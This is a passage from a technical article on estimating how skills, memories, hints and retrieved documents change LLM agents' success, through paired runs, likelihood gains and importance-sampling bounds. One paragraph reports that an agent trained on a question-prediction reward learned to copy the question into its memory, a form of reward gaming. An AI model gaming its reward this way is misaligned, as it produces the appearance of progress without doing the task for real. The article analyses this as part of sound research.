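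They ran each pair once. When they repeated a whole evaluation at temperature zero, the overall success rate still varied by up to 3 points, which they attribute to small numerical differences on the graphics processors. The credits also include any effect of making the prompt longer, and isolating that effect would require a placebo text.

### Why one average per skill can mislead

A skill that raises the success rate by 30 points on half of all tasks and lowers it by 30 points on the other half has an average gain of zero. A developer who deletes it because of that average also loses the improvement on the first half.

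Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Skills Help*, looked for such skills in AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated apps, such as email, shopping and payments. Their library for GPT-5.1 had 103 skills. Because pairing every skill with every task would have taken thousands of runs, they drew 12 random subsets of the library, giving each skill a 40% chance of inclusion, and ran 15 tasks with each subset. For each skill and task, they then calculated the same difference in success rates as TrackRL. This gave their system, ASSAY, 1,545 estimates from 180 runs, but each estimate compares only about five runs that included the skill with about seven that didn't.

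Two of the skills had averages near zero but very different estimates across tasks:

| Skill | Highest estimate | Lowest estimate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check that names in notes match contacts before requesting payments | +0.50, on tasks about shared expenses | −0.67, on tasks with a single app | −0.03 |
| Check the response to every repeated call that changes data | +0.71, on tasks with many changes | −0.23, on tasks that only read data | +0.05 |

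For over 90% of the skills, the highest and lowest estimates differed by more than 0.40. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that nearly every skill helps on some tasks and hurts on others. But they also calculate that, with 12 subsets, a skill with no effect would show a gap above 0.40 almost every time.

A single estimate can have a standard error of up to 0.29. With errors that large, the highest and lowest of 15 estimates would differ by about 1.0 on average through chance alone. The differences for the two skills in the table are 1.17 and 0.94, so they could be noise, even if the explanations for them are plausible. A test on one skill and one task would detect a true effect of 0.30 only 38.5% of the time. With 50 subsets, this would rise to 98%.

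Better evidence comes from using the estimates on new tasks. For each new task, ASSAY predicts every skill's effect by averaging its estimates from the eight most similar of the 15 original tasks, which makes the predictions less noisy than the single estimates. It then hides skills with a predicted effect below −0.10. On 168 new tasks, hiding these skills raised GPT-5.1's success rate from 69.9% to 77.4%.

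Wang and colleagues then reversed the rule and hid the skills with the most positive predictions, and success fell by 4.7 points. Both versions shorten the prompt, so prompt length alone cannot explain why one helps and the other hurts. The test shows that the predictions contain information about the skills. It is weaker evidence that a skill's effect varies between tasks, because hiding the best skills would also lower success if they were equally good on every task.

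### Varying what the model sees in live use

A deployed agent normally answers each question only once, which rules out a paired run. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, propose choosing part of the prompt at random to get the comparison. In their main experiment, the prompt holds up to six memories. The usual retrieval method selects four, and the other two are drawn at random from a pool of about 32.

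The 90 runs have 180 randomly filled places in total, and each memory appears in five or six of them. Behnam and Wang balance the draws to guarantee this, because independent draws would leave about a third of the memories with fewer than five appearances. The estimated effect of a memory is the average result of the runs with it in the prompt minus the average result of the runs without it.

Simply deleting memories from storage would not achieve the same thing. Let $P(m \mid q)$ be the probability that the agent retrieves memory $m$ for question $q$, and let $U_R(m \mid q)$ be the effect of having the memory in the prompt. The effect of keeping the memory in storage is

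$$U(m \mid q) = P(m \mid q) \times U_R(m \mid q).$$

If the agent never retrieves the memory, the first factor is zero and so is the product, however useful the memory would be. The prompts are then identical with and without the memory in storage, so no number of paired runs can measure $U_R$. Readers can easily mistake the zero for proof that the memory has no value.

In one case, the question was which streaming service a user had started using most recently, and the answer was Disney+. The agent had stored a remark about a free trial of Disney+, but the retrieval method ranked it 23rd of 458 memories and never selected it. Randomly removing memories from storage gave an estimated effect of exactly 0 for this remark over 90 runs. Randomly including the remark in the prompt, which happened six times, gave an estimate of +0.70, with a standard error of 0.33.

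On LongMemEval and LoCoMo, two benchmarks with questions about long conversations, the agent never retrieved 54% and 67% of the required memories, respectively. On LongMemEval, random placement raised the probability that a required memory scored higher than an unnecessary one from 0.54 to 0.66, where 0.5 is chance level.

LoCoMo also gives clearer evidence that one average per item is misleading. It has about thirty questions per conversation, and most required memories matter for only one. Behnam and Wang found that a required memory outscored an unnecessary one 78% of the time when they estimated the effect separately for each question, but 58% of the time when they combined the questions into one average per memory.

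A memory's effect also depends on what else is in the prompt. One question was how many hours a user had spent gaming in total. A memory that recorded 10 hours for one game was needed for the correct total, but its estimated effect was −0.26. Without the other records, the model tended to give that game's hours as the total.

The method can't estimate the effect of a memory that the ordinary retrieval always selects, because there is no run without it to compare. Behnam and Wang tried also leaving such memories out at random. This provided the missing comparisons but barely improved the ranking, and when they used the estimates to decide what to delete, the agent lost 10 required memories instead of 6.

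Random placement does little harm to answer quality. The average score for overlap with the correct answer fell from 0.223 to 0.197, a difference that could be chance, though the losses were concentrated on questions the agent already answered well. Choosing the pool is a larger obstacle. Behnam and Wang built theirs knowing which memories the questions required, and the practical selection rules they tried found almost none of these. Without a pool, 180 random places would be spread over a typical store of 487 memories, and most memories would never appear. The LongMemEval experiment also repeated each question 90 times. Real users rarely do that, so a deployed agent would have to combine results from different questions, and doing so weakened the estimates on LoCoMo.

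## Evidence from likelihoods: scoring known correct solutions with and without the text

Each attempt in a paired run ends in a right or wrong answer, so chance can hide a small effect unless there are many runs. Scoring an existing solution avoids this randomness.

### The information gain in ARISE

For a skill $m$, Li and colleagues define the information gain as the average

$$IG(m) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau}\big[\log P(\tau \mid m, q) - \log P(\tau \mid q)\big].$$

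The chain rule turns each log-probability into a sum over tokens. With the skill in the prompt, the sum is

$$\log P(\tau \mid m, q) = \sum_t \log \pi_\theta(\tau_t \mid m, q, \tau_{<t}),$$

and leaving out $m$ gives the sum for the prompt without it.

The symbols have these meanings:

- $m$ is the text of the skill, and $q$ is the problem.
- $\tau$ is a known correct solution to the problem, $\tau_t$ is its token number $t$, and $\tau_{<t}$ stands for all the solution's tokens before that one.
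- $\pi_\theta$ is the probability that the model with weights $\theta$ gives to a token after reading everything to the right of the bar.
- $\mathbb{E}_{\tau}$ is the average over correct solutions.

The problem, the solution and the weights are the same in both terms, and only the first prompt contains the skill. To compute the gain, an experimenter would:

1. Collect solutions whose final answers a program has checked.
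2. Put the skill, the problem and one solution into a single input, run one forward pass, and add up the log-probabilities of the solution's tokens.
3. Do the same without the skill.
4. Subtract the second total from the first.
5. Repeat this for the other solutions and average the differences.

Li and colleagues write the correct solutions as $\tau^+$, which elsewhere in their paper stands for attempts with an above-average reward among the eight attempts at a problem. If it has the same meaning here, the average covers only problems that the model solves on some attempts and fails on others. The easiest problems would contribute no solutions, because when all eight attempts are correct, none has an above-average reward.

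ARISE computes this gain every 100 steps of a 2,000-step training run and stores it with the skill. Scoring each skill-solution pair takes two forward passes, which Li and colleagues consider too much computation to do at every step, so between these steps they use a less demanding estimate based on the rewards. They use the gain only for monitoring, report no values for it, and do not test whether skills with larger gains raise the success rate more. They also give no data for their suggestion that a high utility with a low gain indicates easy problems.

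### A solution with three tokens

Suppose a correct solution to the equation $9^{x+1} = 27^x$ had only three tokens, and the second was the point where it decides to write both sides as powers of 3. A skill that recommends a common base might change the probabilities like this:

| | Without the skill | With the skill | Change in log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Second token | 0.2 | 0.6 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |
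| Third token | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Whole solution | 0.08 | 0.24 | ln 3 ≈ 1.10 |

The total gain is about 1.10, so the skill makes this solution three times as probable. Dividing by the number of tokens gives about 0.37 per token. *SkillScaffold* (2026), which trains agents using skills, interprets a positive per-token gain as a rise in the geometric mean of the token probabilities. Here that mean rises from 0.43 to 0.62.

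The third token's probability does not change in this example because the second token is already in the text when the model predicts the third. Once the solution includes a common base, the model no longer needs the skill to predict what follows. A skill can therefore have most of its effect at a few decisions, even in a solution with thousands of tokens.

### Totals and averages for long solutions

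Suppose the solution has 2,850 tokens, about the length of an ordinary contest response in ARISE, and the skill still changes the probability of only one token, from 0.2 to 0.6. The total gain is still 1.10, but the gain per token is only 0.0004. Averaging over all the routine tokens makes an important decision look negligible.

Summing has a different weakness, because many tiny changes can outweigh one large one. If the skill also lowers the log-probability of each of the other 2,849 tokens by 0.001, perhaps because it makes the solution's style slightly less expected, the total becomes 1.10 − 2.85 = −1.75, even though the skill still makes the right decision more probable. Averaging would not help, since dividing by the length cannot change the sign.

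The choice can change the sign when we combine several solutions. *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that longer answers have log-probabilities of larger magnitude and that averaging over tokens rescales them. It also distinguishes between averaging over all the tokens in a dataset and averaging within each answer first. Suppose a skill has a total gain of +5 on a solution with 100 tokens and −10 on one with 1,000 tokens:

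| Way of combining the two solutions | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the total gains, as in ARISE | (5 − 10) / 2 | −2.5 |
| Average over all tokens | (5 − 10) / 1,100 | −0.0045 |
| Average of the two per-token gains | (0.05 − 0.01) / 2 | +0.02 |

The first two give long solutions more influence, while the third counts both solutions equally. Total gains have the clearest meaning, because they show how much more or less probable the complete solutions become, but per-token gains are easier to compare between solutions of different lengths. A developer should choose one before looking at the results, since the choice can determine whether a skill appears to help.

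A few improbable tokens can also dominate an averaged score. *RLPR* (2025) used the length-adjusted probability of a reference answer as a training reward and found that it varied a lot and was too sensitive to small changes such as synonyms.

For agents, the experimenter also has to decide which tokens to count, because the record of a task contains both the agent's actions and the environment's responses, such as the output of a program. SkillScaffold counts only the tokens the agent wrote. Otherwise, a skill could get a high score by making the program's output easier to predict.

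### What happens to difficulty

We can rearrange the definition for a single solution $\tau$ as

$$\log P(\tau \mid m, q) = \log P(\tau \mid q) + \text{gain}.$$

The first term on the right, the baseline, is usually higher for a solution that the model finds easy, whether or not the skill helps. Subtracting it removes the advantage that easy problems give to a skill's running utility. If a skill leaves every token's probability unchanged, its gain is zero, even if the model solves 90% of the problems where the skill appears.

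Difficulty still limits how large the gain can be. A probability cannot exceed 1, so the gain cannot exceed $-\log P(\tau \mid q)$. The three-token solution has a probability of 0.08 without the skill and could gain at most 2.53. A solution that already has a probability of 0.9 could gain at most 0.11. *InfoMem* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that when a model finds a question easy, a memory has little room to raise the probability of the answer. Two skills are therefore easiest to compare on the same solutions. The equation for ARISE's gain does not specify whether every skill is scored on the same solutions.

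The gain also depends on three other things:

- **The model.** A skill adds little if the model has already learned the method. ARISE keeps training between measurements, so a skill's gain at step 600 and its gain at step 1,900 describe two different models.
- **The prompt format.** The gain includes the effect of ARISE's "SKILL:" label, which appears only when there is a skill. The model sees this label often during training, so the same text under another label might have a different gain.
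- **The stock of solutions.** A skill can make one correct solution more probable and another less so.

The measured gain depends on which known solutions are in the stock. Suppose a model always solves a certain quadratic equation, half the time by factoring and half the time with the quadratic formula, and each method has one standard write-up. A skill that recommends factoring changes the shares to 80% and 20%, while the success rate stays at 100%. The factoring solution then has a gain of ln(0.8/0.5) = 0.47, and the quadratic formula solution has a gain of ln(0.2/0.5) = −0.92.

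If the experimenter collects solutions from attempts with the skill, 80% of them use factoring, and the average gain is +0.19. If the solutions come from attempts without the skill, half of them use factoring, and the average gain is −0.22. The skill has no effect on success, but it looks helpful in the first case and harmful in the second. Solutions written with a skill in the prompt tend to favor that skill. This could affect ARISE, where most attempts after the warm-up have a skill in the prompt. Solutions from another source, such as a textbook, would not favor either prompt, but the model might rarely write anything like them.

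### Ranking documents without a baseline

Comparing likelihoods in this way is older than skill libraries. *When Does Translation Require Context?* (2021) measured how much more likely a translation becomes when the model is also given context. It did this for whole sentences and single words, to find the words that depend most on context. It also pointed out that the measure could work for any task in which a model predicts text from other text.

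Shi, Min and colleagues (2023), in *REPLUG*, used likelihoods to train a retriever, a program that finds documents to put in a language model's prompt. They split passages of 256 tokens in half. The first half $x$ served as the prompt and the second half $y$ as the correct continuation. For each passage, the retriever found 20 documents, and the language model GPT-3 Curie scored the continuation with each document $d$ in the prompt. They then turned the scores into shares that add up to 1:

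$$Q(d \mid x, y) = \frac{e^{P(y \mid d, x)/\beta}}{\sum_{d'} e^{P(y \mid d', x)/\beta}}.$$

A smaller $\beta$ gives the best documents a larger share. Training adjusted the retriever so that the shares it assigned to documents came closer to these, while the language model stayed the same. Taken literally, the formula would make the shares almost equal, because any particular 128-token continuation has a tiny probability. In practice, the method presumably needs a score adjusted for length.

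The formula has no term for $P(y \mid x)$, the continuation's probability without a document, and ranking the documents doesn't require one. Subtracting $P(y \mid x)$ from every score multiplies the numerator and every term in the denominator by $e^{-P(y \mid x)/\beta}$, which cancels out, so the shares stay the same. The same is true if we use log-probabilities.

The baseline matters once we ask whether to use any of the texts, or compare results from different problems. The table gives invented log-probabilities for one correct solution to each of two problems:

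| | No skill | Skill C | Skill D | Gain of C | Gain of D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy problem | −10 | −12 | −11 | −2 | −1 |
| Hard problem | −60 | −50 | −55 | +10 | +5 |

The "No skill" column shows that both skills make the solution to the easy problem less probable. Without it, we could see only that skill D is better than skill C on that problem. We also need the column to compare the two rows. With skill C, the solution to the easy problem has a much higher log-probability (−12) than the solution to the hard one (−50), but the skill helps only on the hard problem. Comparing these raw values would repeat the mistake of judging a skill by its success rate alone.

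REPLUG's shares always add up to 1, so some document gets the largest share even if all 20 make the continuation less probable. This may not matter much if retrieval usually helps, as it did in Shi and colleagues' tests. Across eight models, documents from an untrained retriever reduced the bits needed to encode a large collection of text by 4.7% on average, and documents from the trained retriever by 7.7%. Training the retriever helped less with question answering. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Codex scored 68.3% without documents, 71.4% with the untrained retriever and 71.8% with the trained one.

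### Deciding whether a text helps at all

*Toolformer* (2023) did use a baseline. It trained a language model to call outside tools while writing. To choose training examples in which a call was useful, it kept a call only if seeing the call and its result made the following text easier to predict by at least a set amount. It measured this against making no call or making the call without seeing its result, whichever made the text easier to predict. This method can reject every call for a passage, which a ranking alone can't do.

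Dai, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SePer*, define the usefulness of a retrieved document $d$ to a model $M$ as the change in the probability of the correct answer $a^*$:

$$U(M,d) = P_M(a^* \mid d) - P_M(a^*).$$

SePer estimates the probability of a correct answer by sampling several answers, grouping those with the same meaning, and adding up the probabilities of the groups that match the correct answer. For example, "Peter" and "Peter Bergmann" both correctly answer the question of who Einstein worked with in 1933. The estimate therefore doesn't depend on one exact wording, but the model has to generate new answers. For short factual questions, the result is close to a success gain, since it measures the change in the chance of a correct answer.

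SePer subtracts probabilities, while ARISE subtracts their logarithms. If a document raises the probability of the correct answer from 0.01 to 0.02, the log-likelihood gain is 0.69, the same as for a rise from 0.4 to 0.8. SePer scores these two improvements as 0.01 and 0.40, making the second forty times as large.

Dai and colleagues want the score to be zero if the document is irrelevant or the model already knows the answer. Their proof for irrelevant documents assumes that such a document doesn't change the answer's probability. But as they warn, a long irrelevant document can make a real model perform worse. The score would then be negative, which is more useful to a developer than zero.

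*InfoGain-RAG* (2025) shows how common each outcome can be. It scored documents for 110,000 trivia questions by how much each one changed Qwen2.5-7B's confidence in the correct answer. Its confidence measure smooths the probabilities of neighboring tokens and gives extra weight to the first ones, so the scores are not simple differences in probability. About 70,000 documents scored above 0.5, 150,000 scored below −0.2, and 1.2 million scored between −0.05 and 0.05.

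As with TrackRL's comparisons, the baseline helps explain a score near zero. The document was probably unnecessary if the model was already confident without it, and unhelpful if the model's confidence was low with or without it.

### Using the gain as a training reward

Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, use a likelihood gain to train a model to reason before it predicts the next token of an ordinary text. The model first writes a short thought, which then acts as guidance for the prediction. The reward for a thought $c$ is

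$$r(c) = \log p(x \mid h, c) - \log \bar p(x \mid h),$$

where $x$ is the actual next token, $h$ is the text before it, and $p$ is the current model's probability. The baseline $\bar p$ comes from a second copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the first. After each update, the new weights of this copy are 99.9% its old weights and 0.1% the current model's. The two terms therefore come from slightly different models, so the reward can also include the effect of recent training.

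The model writes several thoughts for the same token, and training compares them with each other. With $G$ thoughts and an average reward of $\bar r$, the strength of the update for thought $i$ depends on its advantage, $A_i = \frac{G}{G-1}(r_i - \bar r)$. Hatamizadeh and colleagues give an example with four thoughts:

| | Thought 1 | Thought 2 | Thought 3 | Thought 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | −0.80 | −0.60 | −0.50 | −0.30 |
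| Advantage | −0.33 | −0.07 | +0.07 | +0.33 |

All four thoughts make the correct token less probable than it is without a thought. Thought 4 lowers its probability by about 26%, but training still makes this thought more likely because the other three lower it more. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that this is sound because moving from worse thoughts to better ones raises the average reward. But someone deciding whether to use a thought at all would choose none of the four, because using no thought gives a gain of zero, which is higher than any of theirs.

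The baseline is the same for all thoughts about one token, so it cancels out of $r_i - \bar r$. According to the paper's formulas, it therefore does not affect the weight updates. This conflicts with the paper's explanation that the slowly changing baseline prevents artificially high rewards. Comparison with the baseline can still show whether thinking helps on average, which the advantages cannot.

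Han and colleagues apply the same idea to an agent that reads a long document in pieces, keeps notes in a short memory, and answers a question from the final memory $M$. Their gain for a correct answer $y^*$ with $|y^*|$ tokens is

$$r_{\text{gain}} = \frac{1}{|y^*|}\Big[\log P_\theta(y^* \mid x, M) - \log P_\theta(y^* \mid x, \varnothing)\Big],$$

where $x$ is the question and $\varnothing$ means an empty memory. Before using the gain in training, they tested whether it could pick out the passage that supports an answer from two altered copies with false facts. An average score of 1 would mean that the right passage always came first, and random ordering would give about 0.61. The gain scored 0.977, compared with 0.727 for the best measure of text similarity. The altered passages probably no longer contained the words of the correct answer, which would have made this test easier for a measure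 that looks for exactly those words.

During training, the agent makes eight attempts at each question. Every correct attempt earns the usual reward, plus an amount that depends on how its gain compares with those of the other correct attempts:

$$\tilde r_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the gains, and $\epsilon$ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The empty-memory term cancels again because it is the same for every attempt at the question. If a question has only one correct attempt, the reward uses the original gain, so the term does not cancel.

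Han and colleagues introduced this step because the size of the gain varies so much between questions. It made a clear difference when they trained a small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with several versions of the reward:

| Reward used in training | CorpusQA | LongMemEval |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers only | 16.4% | 10.0% |
| With the original gains | 16.1% | 11.6% |
| With the rescaled gains | 19.5% | 12.8% |
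| With gains for predicting the question instead of the answer | 18.2% | 8.0% |

CorpusQA consists of questions about collections of documents. The choice of which text the model scores matters, as the last row shows. When the reward depended on how well the memory predicted the question, the agent increasingly copied the question into its memory, which made the question easy to predict but did not help with the answer.

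The baseline can be another text instead of an empty prompt. *HiMPO* (2026), another method for training agents with memory, compares each new version of a memory with the previous one, so the gain measures the value of the latest change. It compares the first version with an empty memory. *IG-Search* (2026) compares the documents a search returns with random documents. In its experiments, an empty baseline gave the worst results, mainly on questions that required several steps.

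## What a likelihood gain implies about the chance of success

The log-likelihood gain measures exactly how a skill changes the probability of one known solution. It is a separate causal claim that the skill makes the model more likely to write a correct solution, whether or not it is the known one. The support that gains give this claim depends on whether the model wrote the measured solutions with or without the skill.

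### Correct solutions written with the hint

Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Hint for Reinforcement Learning*, work out the case in which the guidance was in the prompt. They train one model to write hints for problems that another model, the reasoner, has failed in every attempt. The reasoner practices with the hints but later has to work without them, so they want hints that lead to solutions it could also have found alone. "Try factoring the left-hand side" is one example, whereas a hint that writes out $x^2 - 5x + 6 = (x-2)(x-3)$ does the factoring for the reasoner. To distinguish these two kinds of hint, they average the log-likelihood gain over correct solutions written with the hint, and call the result hint reliance.

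Let $P(\tau)$ be the probability that the model writes solution $\tau$ without the hint, and $P_h(\tau)$ the probability with it. Adding these up over all correct solutions gives the two success rates, $p$ and $p_h$. Dividing by the success rates gives each solution's share of the successes:

$$M(\tau) = \frac{P(\tau)}{p}, \qquad M_h(\tau) = \frac{P_h(\tau)}{p_h}.$$

The gain of one correct solution then splits into two parts:

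$$\log \frac{P_h(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \log \frac{p_h}{p} + \log \frac{M_h(\tau)}{M(\tau)}.$$

The log success ratio, $\log(p_h/p)$, is the same for every correct solution. The other part shows how the hint changes this solution's share of the successes. Averaging over correct solutions written with the hint gives Xia and colleagues' identity:

$$\text{hint reliance} = \log \frac{p_h}{p} + D(M_h \,\|\, M).$$

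$D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two mixes differ. To compute it, we draw solutions from the first mix, divide each one's share in the first mix by its share in the second, and average the logarithms of these ratios. The result is zero if the mixes are identical and positive otherwise, because solutions drawn from the first mix tend to be more common there than in the second.

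Hint reliance can therefore never be lower than the log success ratio. Rearranged, this gives

$$p \ge p_h\, e^{-\text{reliance}}.$$

Xia and colleagues view low reliance as good because it means the model already has a fair chance of succeeding without the hint. But reliance also sets an upper limit on how much the text can help, which matters to a developer who plans to leave it in the prompt. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts alone and half the time with a hint, the reliance must be at least ln 500, or about 6.2. A hint with a reliance of 0.1 can raise the success rate by at most about a tenth of what it was without the hint.

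The ceiling can be far too high, because changes in wording add to the divergence even when they don't affect correctness. Xia and colleagues noticed that introducing the hint with a phrase such as "Here is a hint to help you" made the reasoner write "Given the hint", which is improbable when the prompt contains no hint. They removed the introductory phrase.

Such changes add up in long solutions. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) gave an 8-billion-parameter model the physical setup of hard physics problems as a hint and measured a reliance of 400 to 580 nats (units of natural logarithm). Even a thousandfold rise in the chance of success would account for only 6.9 nats, and the rest would have to be divergence. An average change of 0.04 nats per token gives 400 nats over a 10,000-token derivation. With a reliance of 400 nats, the bound guarantees only that the success rate without the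 hint is at least about $10^{-174}$ of the rate with it. Yang concludes that the bound gives no reason to expect that training with the hint will carry over.

### Correct solutions written without the hint

The same split of the gain works for correct solutions that the model wrote without the hint. We now average over $M$ instead of $M_h$, so the logarithm of $M_h/M$ averages to a negative number:

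$$\text{average gain} = \log \frac{p_h}{p} - D(M \,\|\, M_h).$$

The two averages therefore enclose the log success ratio:

$$\text{average without the hint} \;\le\; \log \frac{p_h}{p} \;\le\; \text{average with the hint}.$$

*Sandwiching the marginal likelihood using bidirectional Monte Carlo* (Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams, 2015) is a precedent in statistics for bounding an unknown quantity from both sides by sampling in two directions. The quantity it bounds is the probability that a statistical model gives to a set of data.

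The bounds imply that the hint raises the chance of success if the average gain is positive on solutions written without the hint, and lowers it if the average gain is negative on solutions written with the hint. With any other result, the hint could raise or lower the chance.

The lower bound is more useful in practice because it uses correct solutions written without the hint. These may already exist from earlier work, and an experimenter can use them to score any number of new hints without generating more text. The upper bound requires correct solutions written with the hint. To collect those, the experimenter has to run attempts with the hint, and can then measure the model's success rate directly from the attempts.

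### An example with two methods

Suppose a problem has two correct methods, X and Y, each with one standard write-up.

| | Method X | Method Y | Either method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability without the hint | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Probability with the hint | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| Change in log-probability | −1.39 | +2.20 | +0.69 |
| Share of successes without the hint | 80% | 20% | 100% |
| Share of successes with the hint | 10% | 90% | 100% |

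The hint doubles the chance of success, so the log success ratio is 0.69. If the experimenter collected correct solutions without the hint, most of them use method X, and the average gain is

$$0.8 \times (-1.39) + 0.2 \times 2.20 = -0.67.$$

If the solutions come from attempts with the hint, most use method Y, and the average is

$$0.1 \times (-1.39) + 0.9 \times 2.20 = +1.84.$$

Both numbers are correct, and both bounds hold. But a developer who read the first as the change in the log of the success rate would delete a hint that doubles that rate. Read the same way, the second would mean that the hint makes success more than six times as likely, which is impossible with a baseline of 25%. Collecting more solutions would not move either average toward 0.69, because their differences from it, 1.36 and 1.15, are the divergences between the two mixes of methods. These divergences are small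 only if the hint leaves the balance between the methods roughly unchanged.

Solutions from any other source are harder to interpret. If $Q$ is the mix of correct solutions in the experimenter's collection, the average gain is

$$\log \frac{p_h}{p} + D(Q \,\|\, M) - D(Q \,\|\, M_h).$$

The average is too high if the collected solutions are more like what the model writes with the hint, and too low if they are more like what it writes without the hint. The average is neither an upper nor a lower bound if the solutions come from a textbook or were written with some other skill in the prompt. Li and colleagues may be using solutions of the latter kind in ARISE.

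These results are about the total gain on a single problem. Averaging gains over problems can hide harm, because a logarithm measures relative change. Suppose a skill raises success on one problem from 0.1% to 0.8% and lowers it on another from 80% to 40%. The average log success ratio is +0.69, but the average success rate falls from about 40% to about 20%. The identities also fail when each gain is divided by the length of the solution, because this gives short solutions more weight. Xia and colleagues do this when they score hints in training, so their proof does not cover the quantity they use.

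### Averaging the ratio instead of its logarithm

The divergence appears because we average logarithms. If we average the probability ratio itself over correct solutions written without the hint, it disappears:

$$\sum_{\tau\ \text{correct}} \frac{P(\tau)}{p} \times \frac{P_h(\tau)}{P(\tau)} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{\tau\ \text{correct}} P_h(\tau) = \frac{p_h}{p}.$$

In the example, the hint multiplies the probability of method X by 0.25 and that of method Y by 9. The average is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9 = 2, which equals the true ratio. This is importance sampling, which means reweighting draws from one distribution to learn about another.

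The calculation requires coverage, which means that if the model could write a correct solution with the hint, it must also have some chance of writing it without the hint. Suppose the model never used method Y without the hint. Every collected solution would then use method X, and the average would be 0.25, even though the true ratio would be 0.50/0.20 = 2.5. The estimate leaves out successes that only the hint makes possible, and those successes may be the best reason to use the hint.

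A language model gives every token some probability, so coverage holds in principle, but common sampling settings remove it. With top-p sampling at 0.85, for example, the model chooses at each step only from the smallest set of most probable tokens whose combined probability reaches 85%, so it can never write a solution that needs a token outside that set. *SkillScaffold* uses this setting on three of its four benchmarks, but it averages logarithms and does not rely on the ratio.

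Even with full coverage, the average can be far off when a few solutions have very large ratios. In the example, a sample of five correct solutions has a 33% chance of including none that use method Y. The estimate is then 0.25, so a hint that doubles the chance of success appears to cut it by three quarters. All five ratios are also identical, so the error can't be detected from the sample. With 100 solutions, the standard error is still 0.35.

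Long texts make this much worse, because the ratio for a whole solution is the product of the ratios for its tokens. If a hint makes every token 1% more probable, the ratio is 2.7 for a solution of 100 tokens and about 21,000 for one of 1,000. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) describes the same problem in reinforcement learning, where trainers reweight text that a slightly different model produced. There, the ratios for long records of agents' work can span several orders of magnitude, and a few samples can dominate the average.

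Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, proved how many samples such an average needs. If the logarithms of the ratios cluster around their mean, as they often do in large systems, the number is roughly

$$n \approx e^{D(M_h \| M)}.$$

This is the same divergence that separates hint reliance from the log success ratio, so the ratio is hard to estimate when hint reliance is a poor approximation to it. A divergence averaging 0.01 per token adds up to 28.5 over a solution of 2,850 tokens, and the experimenter would need about two trillion correct solutions to estimate the ratio. In Yang's physics experiments, the number would be around $10^{170}$, even if the hint made success a thousand times as likely.

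With far fewer samples, the estimate is usually too low. *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026), which applies this result to simulations of rare events, explains that the samples with most of the weight have not been drawn yet. Helpful guidance would therefore usually look harmful. Chatterjee and Diaconis also warn against judging the estimate by the spread of the ratios in the sample, because that spread can be small for the same reason.

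Taking the geometric mean of the token ratios, which amounts to dividing the log-likelihood gain by the length, keeps the numbers manageable but changes what they measure. *VESPO* (2026), a paper on training language models on text from their earlier versions, points out that two texts with the same average per token then get the same weight regardless of length. In the example where each token becomes 1% more probable, the geometric mean is 1.01 for both solutions, although one became 2.7 times as probable and the other 21,000 times.

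### An assumption that links the score to success

*SkillScaffold* instead assumes a link between its score and the success gain. For each task, the model makes four attempts without a skill. To compute the utility $U$ of a candidate skill, *SkillScaffold* subtracts the average gain per token on the failed attempts from the average on the successful ones and halves the difference. If all four attempts succeed, $U$ is the average gain per token, and if all four fail, it is the negative of that average. *SkillScaffold* then uses the skill with the highest utility if that utility is positive.

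The assumption is that constants $a > 0$ and $b \ge 0$ exist such that the success gain $G$ of every candidate satisfies

$$G \ge aU - b.$$

Four attempts give only an estimate of $U$. Suppose the estimate is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, and we use a skill only if its estimated utility is above a threshold $t$. The true utility is then above $t - \varepsilon$, so

$$G > a(t - \varepsilon) - b.$$

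A threshold of at least $\varepsilon + b/a$ therefore rules out harm. For example, with the invented constants $a = 2$, $b = 0.04$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a threshold of 0.03 is enough. *SkillScaffold* sets the threshold to 0 in its experiments. With the same invented constants, a skill that passes at 0 could still lower the success rate by almost 6 percentage points.

The bound limits only the harm from skills that the rule accepts. The rule can still reject a skill that helps a lot, like the hint in the example with two methods.

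For one simple score, we can prove the assumption instead of making it. Let $L$ be the average total gain on correct solutions written without the skill. The lower bound gives $p_h \ge p\,e^L$, and $e^L - 1$ is never less than $L$, so

$$G = p_h - p \ge p\,(e^L - 1) \ge pL.$$

This is the assumption with $a = p$ and $b = 0$. The proof does not carry over to *SkillScaffold*'s utility, for two reasons:

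- **It averages over tokens.** Suppose method X takes 100 tokens and method Y takes 2,000. A skill raises the probability of X from 0.10 to 0.15 and lowers that of Y from 0.40 to 0.20. The success rate falls from 50% to 35%, but the average gain per token on correct solutions is +0.0005, because the improvement is concentrated in the short solution. If all four attempts succeeded, the rule would probably accept this skill whenever at least one of them used X.
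- **It gives credit for making observed failures less probable.** The model may simply fail in other ways. The lower bound also works for failures, but it helps only in the opposite direction: if a skill makes the observed failures more probable on average, in total log-probability, the failure rate has risen. A drop in their probability guarantees nothing.

The assumption therefore needs testing. *SkillScaffold*'s analysis gives no values for $a$, $b$ or $\varepsilon$, and it applies the assumption only to the current model and task. A developer could estimate the constants by comparing utilities with success gains from paired runs, then check on new tasks whether any skill does worse than the formula allows. A model that is still training would need new checks as it changes. If the formula holds for most skills only when $b$ is large, the safe threshold may be so high that it rejects nearly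 every skill.

### Scoring only the final answer

Many of these difficulties arise because a correct solution can be written in many ways. Scoring only the final answer does not avoid them, even though a problem often has only one correct answer, such as $x = 2$. When a model reasons in writing before it answers, the probability of the answer depends on what it wrote.

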